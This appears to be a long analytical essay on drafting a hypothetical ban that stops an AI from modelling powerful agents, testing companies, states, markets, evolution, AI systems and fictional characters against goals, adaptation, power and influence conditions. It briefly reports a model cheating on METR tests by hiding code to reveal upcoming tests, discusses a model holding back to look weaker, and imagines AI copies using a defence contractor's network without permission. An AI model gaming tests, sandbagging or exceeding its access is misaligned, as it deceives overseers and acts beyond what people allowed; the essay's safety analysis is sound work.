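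Some underrating would happen even without such a motive. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky notes that an observer who judges another mind's plans by their own probabilities will underestimate a mind whose probabilities are better. The main sign of this is that the other mind's plans keep working better than the observer expected. A relative threshold would therefore be least reliable for entities more capable than the modeller, where missing an agent does the most harm.

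A fixed threshold can accidentally become relative to the modeller, as a test based on Dennett's intentional stance would. Yudkowsky describes his measure of optimisation as the surprise an observer would feel at an outcome if nothing were optimising for it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that nothing would be an optimiser to somebody who knew everything. If a rule set the threshold at 20 bits but let the modeller supply the probabilities, every improvement in the modeller's knowledge could lower everyone else's score. People must therefore set the default probabilities and write them down before the modeller improves.

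Fixed thresholds also have problems. If the typical firm gained one bit a year, a firm with 15 bits today would reach the 20-bit line in five years, and the ban would gradually cover ordinary businesses. People could review the number on a schedule, as legislators do with tax bands, but an upgrade to the modeller shouldn't automatically trigger a review. A 20-bit threshold also leaves out a firm with 15 bits, which may endanger a modeller with only 12. The simplest answer is to cover any entity that exceeds either the fixed number or the modeller's own power. Upgrading the modeller would then never remove an entity above the fixed number from the ban.

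### Task length as a stand-in for AI systems

For AI systems, a drafter could use an existing measure, the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rates to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

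*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR had just raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

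A threshold needs less precision than a trend line. If the rule covered AI systems with a horizon above 4 hours, Opus 4.6 would count at either end of its interval, even if nobody could tell whether its horizon was 20 hours or 60. When a system's interval spans the threshold, a drafter who cares most about not missing powerful agents should use the upper end.

Deciding what counts as success is harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which it detected at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it was about to face. A test of honest programming skill should count that as a failure, but a test for a ban on modelling powerful agents should count it as a success, because it is evidence of the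 ability the ban is meant to cover.

By September, METR (2026) was testing capabilities on five difficult tasks for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models' judgement lagged behind, as METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

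The same system can fall on either side of a threshold depending on the tasks used to measure it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares benchmark estimates with records of real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the real tasks were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after the essay adjusted OpenAI's figure upward. The benchmark estimates were roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. A 4-hour threshold at that success rate would cover these systems if it were based on the benchmark estimates, but not if it were based on the work records.

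Time horizons are also a poor measure of influence. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. None of the original tasks involved interacting with other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource. An AI's time horizon also stays the same if somebody gives it control of an investment fund.

METR's newer "expenditure horizon" does take money into account. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* defines it as the budget at which an AI and human workers would achieve the same improvement. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Regulators could use dollars to compare a company with a program, but only on a task that both can do.

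### The draft rule in full

The complete draft rule is only an illustration. Its numbers are placeholders, and no developer or regulator has proposed it. It would forbid the modeller to predict the choices of any entity, real or seriously possible, that meets four conditions:

1. **Goals.** Some goal stated in terms of the rule's listed outcomes achieves at least a quarter of the maximum possible MEG, and at least 5 nats in total.
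2. **Adaptation.** When the modeller's responses to it change, the entity recovers at least half of what the best new policy would gain. The entity includes anyone who could revise its policy within a year.
3. **Power.** Within a year, it could bring about a listed outcome that would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance if it had kept to its usual routine, or it has more power than the modeller by the same measure. For an AI system that nobody can score this way, the upper end of its 50 per cent time horizon exceeds 4 hours.
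4. **Influence.** It could represent the modeller and act, or adopt a policy, so as to change what the modeller does.

The power condition is the weakest. Two careful testers using different defaults could score the same steelmaker at 10 bits and at 3, and no experiment would show which was right. For the other conditions, researchers have at least run MEG and worked through the adaptation test in miniature worlds, and an investigator could often judge influence from an entity's past dealings with the modeller.

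Without the "powerful" condition, the rule would be much too broad, because most adults have goals, adapt, and could email the modeller a demand. But the condition exempts a lone blackmailer who knows one damaging secret about an operator. If nobody can agree on the default, the drafter could lower the threshold to 10 bits, which would miss fewer agents but forbid more harmless models.

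## Applying the tests to companies, states, markets and evolution

A steelmaker sets a price only when someone who works there sets it. States, markets and evolution also consist of smaller things that act, so a drafter has to decide whether the whole meets the draft rule's four conditions (goals, adaptation, power and influence) or only some of its members do. If the rule covered only the members, the AI would still be allowed to predict what the company does as a unit.

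### The three judges

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises an influential account of group agency by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On this account, a group is an agent in its own right only if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The members needn't share the group's beliefs or desires. In a steelmaker, the sales forecast could represent the world, the profit target could motivate the company, and the board could process both at its monthly meeting.

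Keeping such states consistent is harder for a group than for a person. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if he did a certain thing and had a contractual duty not to do it.

| | Did he do it? | Did he have a duty not to? | Is he liable? |
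|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on each question, it holds that the defendant did the act, that he had a duty not to do it, and that he isn't liable.

The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant wins, or by voting only on the two premises and deducing liability from them, in which case he loses. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) shows that voting on premises can commit a group to something that every member opposes. Suppose three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Each would agree if the danger were serious, the equipment effective and the loss of pay bearable, but each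 doubts a different one of these. All three therefore oppose giving up the pay rise, but each premise has two votes out of three, so the company gives it up if it votes on the premises.

Pettit argues that groups with a purpose are bound to impose consistency on themselves in a way like this. Even if they never vote on premises, a past decision will eventually imply what they should decide on a new question, and their vote on that question may go the other way. He concludes that groups that reason collectively are subjects in their own right.

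*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes this. It reports an empirical test of the dilemma that found no discontinuity between a group's attitudes and those of its members, so it treats the problem as one of institutional design. That seems right for prediction, because anybody who knew the three workers' views on the premises and the voting rule could work out the result. They would also have to allow for a worker who votes against a premise she accepts in order to avoid the conclusion it leads to. The drafters of a ban don't need to settle the dispute, because a modeller can learn from the company's past decisions how it would react to a demand, whether or not it has a mind of its own.

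### Why no voting rule guarantees one set of goals

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't fully solve the court's problem. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective views if it lets each member hold any consistent set of views, gives every member equal weight, and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

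The theorem resembles an older one by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rankings. Suppose a group wants a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. The rule should respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options only by how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that any rule that does all this makes one member a dictator.

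A company's board can make choices that no utility function describes. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a steelworks. One ranks the sites A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the company starts with C and pays $1 million for each change that a majority wants, it moves to B, then to A, then back to C, and is $3 million poorer.

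Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can guarantee that a board won't behave like this, though a particular board may not. According to List, majority voting works if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The three judges can't be lined up this way, but five directors who differ only in how much risk they will take might be.

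If the directors' views can be ordered along a single scale, a model of the middle director is a model of the company's decisions. The same is true of a firm whose founder decides everything. A ban that covered only the company or only the director would therefore achieve very little.

### A steelmaker under the four conditions

Whether a steelmaker meets the goals condition depends on how well its managers agree. Suppose the tester has a record of whether the firm raised or lowered its price each quarter, and a model of the market accurate enough to show which choice would have earned more. If the firm chose the more profitable option 80 per cent of the time, it passes after 26 choices, like the 80 per cent mouse, but those choices take six and a half years. If it did so only 75 per cent of the time, its MEG is 19 per cent of the maximum and it fails however long the record is. A firm with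 quarrelling directors might therefore escape the rule, even though any one of them could still send the modeller a threat.

A company can also have a goal that none of its parts pursues. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a similar case in AI, the actor-critic system. The critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither component tries to maximise the real reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler model, with one agent maximising that reward, correctly describes the pair. A sales team that wants good appraisals and a manager who wants her appraisals to be accurate might together pursue profit in the same way. The tester should therefore score the company's decisions, whatever the staff say about their motives.

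The steelmaker easily passes the adaptation test, because its board can decide at its next meeting to stop offering discounts if the modeller stops responding to them.

On power, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says that companies far exceed any individual at tasks they can split among many people, but gain much less on tasks that don't divide. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. If a company the size of Microsoft had played Go against the world champion in 2010, it probably wouldn't have played far above the level of its strongest employee, and it would have lost. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. That is a reason not to call companies superintelligences, but the draft rule counts money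 as well as strategic skill, so a large steelmaker still exceeds the threshold.

In the draft rule's power condition, every outcome on the list needs a minimum size. If an outcome is listed only as "money changes hands", a small bakery meets the condition because it could give its savings to a charity, which nothing in its routine would lead it to do. For the verdicts in this section, the placeholder thresholds are a transfer of at least $100 million or a change in who controls a large data centre.

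The influence condition is the easiest for a company to meet. Its staff can read about the modeller and write to it, and Arbital notes that companies can use realistic psychological models of people to deceive them. The same entry gives a reason to discount companies' most extreme threats. If a company threatened to have a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people taking the legal risk wouldn't receive all the benefit, so they might well refuse. But employees would risk almost nothing by carrying out a threat to sue or to stop delivering steel.

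### States and their constitutions

People routinely describe a state as wanting something. Jørgensen and colleagues tested when that is a good way to predict one, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total, and each country sets its level by some voting procedure. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with the utility function

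U = Aq − Bq² − DQ².

The country's best choice, given what the others do, is q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q, where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences.

Take two countries, each with A = 10, B = 1 and D = ½. Each chooses a pollution level of 2.5, so the total is 5. If a campaign lowers A to 6 in one country, that country cuts its pollution to 1 and the other raises its own to 3. Nothing has changed among the second country's citizens, but the one-agent model predicts the rise because it treats the country as responding to its neighbour.

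In the simulation, this method's accuracy depended on the voting procedure. When the median vote decided, the prediction errors were 89 per cent smaller than those of a baseline that assumed pollution stayed at its old level. They were 95 per cent smaller under a scheme called VCG, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. But when one randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the errors were 9 per cent larger than the baseline's. So the same population may be predictable as a single agent under one voting procedure but not under another.

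Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. It is also close to the easiest possible case, because each country decides a single number, and citizens who disagree about one number can usually be ranked from low to high, much as in List's line of directors. A real cabinet decides hundreds of connected questions and may contradict itself, as the three judges did.

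States pose a more practical problem for the draft rule. If a government makes three major yes-or-no decisions a year and its goals predict 80 per cent of them, the tester needs almost nine years of data to reach 5 nats. Many governments don't last that long. The tester could include smaller decisions, such as tariff changes and votes at the United Nations, which would provide enough data within months. States clearly meet the other conditions. Ministers can change policy when the modeller changes its behaviour, they control armies and budgets, and they can contact the modeller or give its operators orders.

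The influence condition also exempts states that no longer exist. The Roman Empire had goals and enormous power, but it can't represent or act on the modeller. The modeller could still study most of history, but couldn't use an old government's records mainly to predict its successor.

### Total demand and the single buyer

A market differs from a company because nobody has to reconcile the traders' aims. In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the rationality of the people in a market implies little about the market as a whole. Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount that people want to buy minus the amount on offer. Even if every person maximises a utility function, total excess demand can be almost any continuous function of relative prices, provided there are at least as many people as goods. The only other restriction is that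 the total value of what people want to buy must equal the total value of what they want to sell.

For example, one trader owns 35 tonnes of steel and always wants three tonnes of steel for each tonne of wheat. Another owns 35 tonnes of wheat and always wants three tonnes of wheat for each tonne of steel. Each sells what he has at the going prices and spends the proceeds.

| Wanted at these prices per tonne | Steel $2, wheat $1 | Steel $1, wheat $2 |
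|---|---|---|
| Steel owner | 30 steel, 10 wheat | 21 steel, 7 wheat |
| Wheat owner | 7 steel, 21 wheat | 10 steel, 30 wheat |
| Total | 37 steel, 31 wheat | 31 steel, 37 wheat |

Both totals cost $105 at the prices where the traders want them. At the left-hand prices, the right-hand total would have cost only $99, so a single buyer who chose the left-hand total must prefer it. At the right-hand prices, the left-hand total would have cost $99, so the same buyer must prefer the right-hand total. No single maximiser could make both choices. The traders together can, because expensive steel makes the steel owner richer, and he is the one who wants steel.

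Some markets may still behave like one buyer. The theorem only removes the presumption that they do.

### A market that loses nothing and wants nothing

The board with three sites lost $3 million by going in a circle. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system can avoid such sure losses without maximising anything. His example is a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both will agree to add a missing topping, but one of them will always veto swapping pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. The committee therefore keeps whichever it has, and nobody can lead it round in a circle.

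In Wentworth's account, a market works like this committee because no trader accepts a deal that leaves him worse off. The market's response to an offer depends on who currently holds the wealth, which you can't tell from the prices. Two steel markets with identical prices might react differently to the same news if cautious firms hold most of the money in one and reckless firms hold most of it in the other.

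Wentworth later decided he had been wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he credits Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, with persuading him that the traders would do better by signing contracts. Suppose John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushrooms, but John vetoes any change from mushrooms to anchovies, and David vetoes any change from anchovies to pepperoni. If each agrees to drop his veto some of the time, they can arrange for mushrooms to become anchovies as often as anchovies become pepperoni. They then get anchovies as often as before, mushrooms less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. Groups that keep finding such deals will tend towards a single utility function.

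*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes two requirements for having a utility function. A system must resist anyone trying to pump money out of it, and it must never pass up free money. The pizza committee meets the first requirement but not the second, because it passes up the gains from a contract.

*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weaknesses in the new argument. Traders may expect different offers, their valuations may change over time, and bargaining may break down. The post also says that most economists don't think real markets behave like one agent, and asks why, if they don't, nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts. The most likely answer is that the contracts would cost more to negotiate and enforce than they would earn. If so, the exclusion of markets from the ban depends on a cost that could fall. A market of AI traders that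 could sign binding contracts cheaply might come to act as one agent, so a drafter should review the exclusion periodically.

For now, an ordinary market probably fails the goals condition, since no stable goal stated in terms of the listed outcomes is likely to predict its behavior well. Without a goal, nobody can say what the market's best new policy would be, so the adaptation test can't be applied. Markets can ruin companies and governments, but the draft rule's power condition compares what an entity could do with what it usually does, and a market has no other way of behaving.

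Ordinary market pressure does not meet the influence condition, though it can look like a threat. Suppose the modeller plans a government's budget, and lenders charge more interest whenever it plans a bigger deficit. Each lender charges more because the loan has become riskier, and would do so even if the modeller could not change the budget. The modeller can therefore safely predict the higher rate, as it can a hurricane. If the lenders agreed to keep rates high until the budget changed, they would be a group with a goal, and the rule should then cover that group.

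### Selection and its products

Natural selection is an optimiser without a mind. In essays from 2007, Yudkowsky describes it as building eyes and wings by accumulating accidents that happened to leave more descendants. It can't look ahead, so a change that would pay off only after some later change usually disappears first. It is also slow. Yudkowsky quotes a formula for the time a useful gene takes to spread through a population of N, if it raises reproduction by a fraction s:

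generations ≈ 2 ln(N) / s.

A new gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 animals, and it has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all.

Biologists often treat an organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), defends this where the organism's traits all contribute to one overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose. For example, a hare's ears, legs and colouring all help it to escape foxes. The unity can break down, as when house mice carry a stretch of DNA that a male passes to far more than half his offspring, although males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

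Okasha is more doubtful about treating selection itself as an agent, a Mother Nature who chooses among designs. Forest trees illustrate one problem. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so tall trees spread. But once every tree is tall, each gets about as much light as before and has to maintain a long trunk. Somebody who assumed that selection aims at a thriving forest would wrongly predict short trees.

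Natural selection fails the draft rule's goals condition because it doesn't favour any particular owner of money or computing hardware. If the condition also listed number of descendants, a population of bacteria might meet it.

Evolution can also pass the adaptation test. Suppose the modeller chooses a hospital's antibiotics and switches to a new drug that one bacterium in a million can resist. If the ratio of resistant to vulnerable bacteria doubles every generation, half the population is resistant after about 20 generations, which could take less than a day. A human gene with a 3 per cent advantage would take 768 generations to spread, or about 19,000 years. The draft rule sets no deadline for adapting. A one-year deadline would exclude elephants but not bacteria.

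The bacteria still fail the influence condition. Their resistance may well cause the modeller to prescribe a different treatment. But nothing in the population represents the modeller, and the resistant strain would have spread just as fast if the modeller had never reacted.

Weeds are a harder case because a trait can spread among them through its effect on somebody's decisions. Barnyard grass in rice fields has come to look like young rice because farmers pull up the weeds they can tell apart from the rice, and a weeding robot could have the same effect. But the resemblance appeared only after farmers had pulled up many generations of weeds. Selection responds to deaths that have already occurred and involves no prediction of how a modeller would react. A modeller that merely thinks about barnyard grass won't find a demand to comply with, so the grass poses none of the danger that the aliens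 with the box do.

### What each inclusion would cost

If the definition included companies, the modeller could still provide statistics about them. A bank could ask it what share of steelmakers with a given level of debt fail within a year, but not whether a particular steelmaker would default if the bank refused to extend its loan, which is often what a bank wants to know.

Counting states as powerful agents would end political forecasting and weaken much other work. In an epidemic with 1,000 new cases, for example, each case might lead to 1.3 others if the schools stay open and 0.8 if they close. After five rounds of infection, there would be about 3,700 new cases per round with the schools open and about 330 with them closed. An AI that can't predict whether the government will close the schools can't narrow that range, but it can report both figures and leave a person to judge which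 is likelier. Much of epidemiology could continue this way, with the AI making conditional forecasts and people predicting what governments will do.

Extending the ban to markets and evolution would rule out more useful work and remove little danger. The AI would lose most of economics, including forecasts of the price of bread, if it couldn't model markets. Without modelling evolution, it couldn't predict how quickly an insect will become resistant to a pesticide or which strain of influenza next winter's vaccine should target, so epidemiology would suffer even where no government was involved.

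### What each exclusion leaves open

A group that doesn't qualify as a powerful agent can still have members that do. A steelmaker whose directors quarrel may fail the goals condition, but its chief executive, who can close a plant, may meet all four conditions, as may an AI system that runs its purchasing. The rule should therefore test the members whether or not the group qualifies.

A permitted model of a whole market can reveal the behaviour of an agent that the ban forbids modelling. If one steelmaker sells 90 per cent of a country's steel, a detailed forecast of the steel price is also a forecast of that firm's decisions. A drafter could permit models of a market only where no entity covered by the ban accounts for more than, say, a tenth of the trade.

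A group may also qualify even if none of its members does. Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly concerned with this possibility in AI, where several simple systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. Testing every group would be impractical, since even 20 firms can form more than a million groups of two or more. The rule would therefore need a trigger for testing a group, such as shared management, a binding contract or a private channel of communication.

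Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that could quickly rule out some groups. If no member ever changes its policy in response to anything, the group isn't an agent in any useful sense, provided that the description of the group keeps every distinction in what the group observes. This would exempt a street of thermostats, but it would also exempt a set of AI systems with frozen policies, and some of those policies might contain standing threats.

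An AI allowed to simulate natural selection without limit could start with microbes on a distant planet and, through steps that are each permitted, end up modelling the hostile aliens that the ban was written to exclude. The exemption for evolution should therefore cover gene frequencies and similar statistics, and end as soon as a simulated organism itself meets the four conditions.

| Entity | Goals | Adaptation | Power | Influence | Verdict and reason |
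|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Usually, unless the managers are badly divided | Yes | Only large firms | Yes | Large firms are inside, because they can work out what the modeller would concede and ask for it |
| States | Usually, given a long enough record | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the state no longer exists | Existing states are inside; the modeller may give conditional forecasts |
| Markets | Probably not | Undefined without a goal | Great effects, but no routine to compare them with | No, unless traders collude | Outside, because nobody sets prices in order to sway the modeller; dominant firms and cartels are inside |
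| Evolution | No, for the listed outcomes | Yes for bacteria; too slow for large animals | Great effects, but no routine to compare them with | No, since it can't represent the modeller | Outside, but organisms that it produces may be inside |

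## Applying the tests to AI systems and simulated characters

A tester scoring a steelmaker can identify it by its name, accounts and directors, but nothing comparable marks where one AI system ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary household in 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection and starts 17 copies of itself. Some copies consult another company's model, and a group of small, cheap models tests the router. Three months later the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can establish which system approved the connection to that network.

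The household might contain one AI actor, because all the copies started out identical, or 18, because each had its own task and memory. The other companies' models could raise the number. Whoever applies the draft rule has to decide how to count AI actors before running any test.

### What counts as one AI system

Researchers don't agree on which AI systems to call agents. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) sorts the available tests under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency in memory and intent). A system can have more or less of each.

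The compendium builds on an earlier paper, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025), which also set a minimum. Bent's minimum requires an agent to change its surroundings in a lasting and measurable way, pursue objectives through multi-step plans, and keep track of the state of its surroundings between interactions. A basic chatbot fails the first requirement, and a model that handles each input afresh fails the third.

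These criteria work well for making research on agents comparable, but they would define a ban poorly. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and plans its route could meet all three, while a frozen AI with a standing rule to wipe the modeller's backups might fail because it may handle each input afresh. The criteria do help to choose what to test, because they describe a working system rather than the file of weights, the numbers that training produced.

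Suppose a shipping company uses an AI model to buy steel. A tester could draw the boundary in four places, and the result under the draft rule depends on which one the tester chooses.

| What the tester examines | Goals | Adaptation | Power | Influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights, stored as a file | No choices to score | Only through developers who can retrain it | None until someone runs it | None until someone runs it | Outside |
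| One running copy that only exchanges text | Probably, after enough choices | Yes, within a conversation | Only through its readers | Only if the modeller or its operators read the text | Usually outside |
| The same copy with email and a bank account | Probably, after enough choices | Yes | Depends on its skill and budget | Yes | Inside if it exceeds the threshold |
| Many copies working together | Yes, if they share a goal | Yes, if they coordinate | Can exceed that of any one copy | Yes | Inside, sometimes when no single copy is |

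Connecting a model to tools usually changes whether it counts as a powerful agent. The draft rule's fallback for AI systems, a time horizon above 4 hours, can hide this change. METR measures the time horizon of a model that has software tools, so a tester who applied the same figure to a chat-only copy would overstate its power. The tester should use a figure for the setup being judged.

The number of copies matters too, partly because many copies run too briefly to test alone. Suppose each of 17 copies makes two yes-or-no choices before it shuts down, and a goal predicts the choices correctly 80 per cent of the time. One copy scores about 0.4 nats, far below the 5 the rule requires, but the 17 together score about 6.6. The tester may add the scores only if the copies follow the same policy, as they should if they have the same weights and instructions.

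Arbel and colleagues propose grouping AI systems by their goals. They compare the problem to governing identical twins, Anna and Betty, when nobody can tell which one misbehaved. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. By the same reasoning, a tester should treat copies with a shared goal as one entity and copies with rival goals as separate entities.

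The tester must know the goals before drawing the boundary, but can't measure them until the boundary is drawn. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. As a legal remedy, they propose a registered "algorithmic corporation", owned by people and run by AI systems. Every act of the corporation would need a digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because any others could spend the corporation's money on their own projects.

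A drafter could treat everything done under one certificate as the work of one entity. This would be convenient for ordinary commerce, but no corporations defined this way exist yet, and a system attempting extortion would have a strong incentive to send its demand without a certificate.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Once the tester has chosen an entity, the goals condition is still hard to apply, because a system may do badly at a task either because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that earlier measures, including MEG, don't separate these two causes. The objection is partly fair, because although MEG allows for limited success, a clumsy system that tries hard will still usually score lower than a skilful one.

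Their own measure is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the system's average result, R_random is the average result of choosing at random, and R_able is the result the system would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it fully uses its abilities, so a weak system can score 1.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading is noisy. If its skill at measuring would let it build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

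To estimate R_able, the researchers tested each ability separately. They asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest.

The other three tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined everything, and the model wasn't told the heights. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

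Most of the models didn't use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short of a score of 1 on the two tasks that required measuring, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

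The long conversation doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers led Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that some of a model's goal-directedness carries over from one task to another.

A system with a low score may still have goals, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short, a goal that conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The results are also old for this field, and they leave out reasoning models, which often spoiled the test by inventing the environment's replies.

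R_able may be the most useful part of the method for a ban, because the draft rule's power condition depends on what an entity could do. A tester should therefore credit the builder in the example with 17 centimetres, not 16. This works only if the model tries harder on the short tests than on the full task. A model that held back equally on both would appear weak but trying its hardest.

A later experiment shows how a tester could attribute the wrong goal to a system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

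The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. Keys usually matter in puzzles of this kind, which explains this behaviour as well as a desire for keys would. A tester who listed "has the key" among the outcomes might still conclude that the model wanted keys. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A tester with access to the network can therefore check whether a bad move followed from a mistaken belief.

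### Characters and the system that produces them

These experiments treat a language model as one entity with one level of effort. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend a different description, based partly on a 2022 post by a writer called Janus. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. If the text so far is a conversation with a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. On this view, the model is a simulator, and the assistant is one of the many characters it can produce.

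The simulator doesn't have to settle on one character. A conversation fits a range of possible characters, and each new line narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person who answers the questions picks an object at the start, but a language model can answer without picking one, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers, and if asked to generate that reply again, it may name a different one.

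Under the draft rule, a tester should score a character together with the simulator that runs it and the tools the simulator can use. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator is more powerful than any of its characters, since it can produce all of them, but has no goals of its own. A character appears to have goals but can do nothing unless the simulator runs. A tester who examined them separately could therefore clear the simulator for lack of goals and the character for lack of power. Yet if the simulator can send email or move money, the two together can carry out a threat. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone who had lost real money would take little comfort in knowing that the system was only playing a role.

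The paper mainly covers models trained only to predict text. It warns that the distinction between simulator and character may not hold after developers train a model further, as they do with commercial assistants. The stable ranking that Everitt and colleagues found is weak evidence of lasting traits in such models, because all their tests gave the models a similar role.

### A villain who knows everything

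Suppose a novelist asks the modeller to write a villain who foresees every move his enemies make. The competence that the simulation shows matters for the ban, not the unlimited power that the story gives him. The villain can break any code in the book because whoever writes the book also invents the code and its solution. If a reader gives him a real cipher, he can solve it only if the modeller can.

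A character may also show less competence than its modeller. A modeller that plays chess at grandmaster level might still write bad moves for a foolish character. To measure a character's competence, the tester could give it problems with checkable answers, such as ciphers and chess positions, and compare its results with the modeller's own. The story's description of the character's abilities shouldn't count as evidence either way.

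By this measure, the villain usually falls outside the ban. His goals may predict his speeches very well, but he can't transfer $100 million or seize a data centre. If he works out that an AI is writing him and demands a chapter in which he wins, the demand has no force, because he can't punish a refusal outside the book. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a character who makes a similar discovery. Someone runs a company by simulating interviews with Bill Gates, and the simulated Gates concludes from the questions that he is in a simulation.

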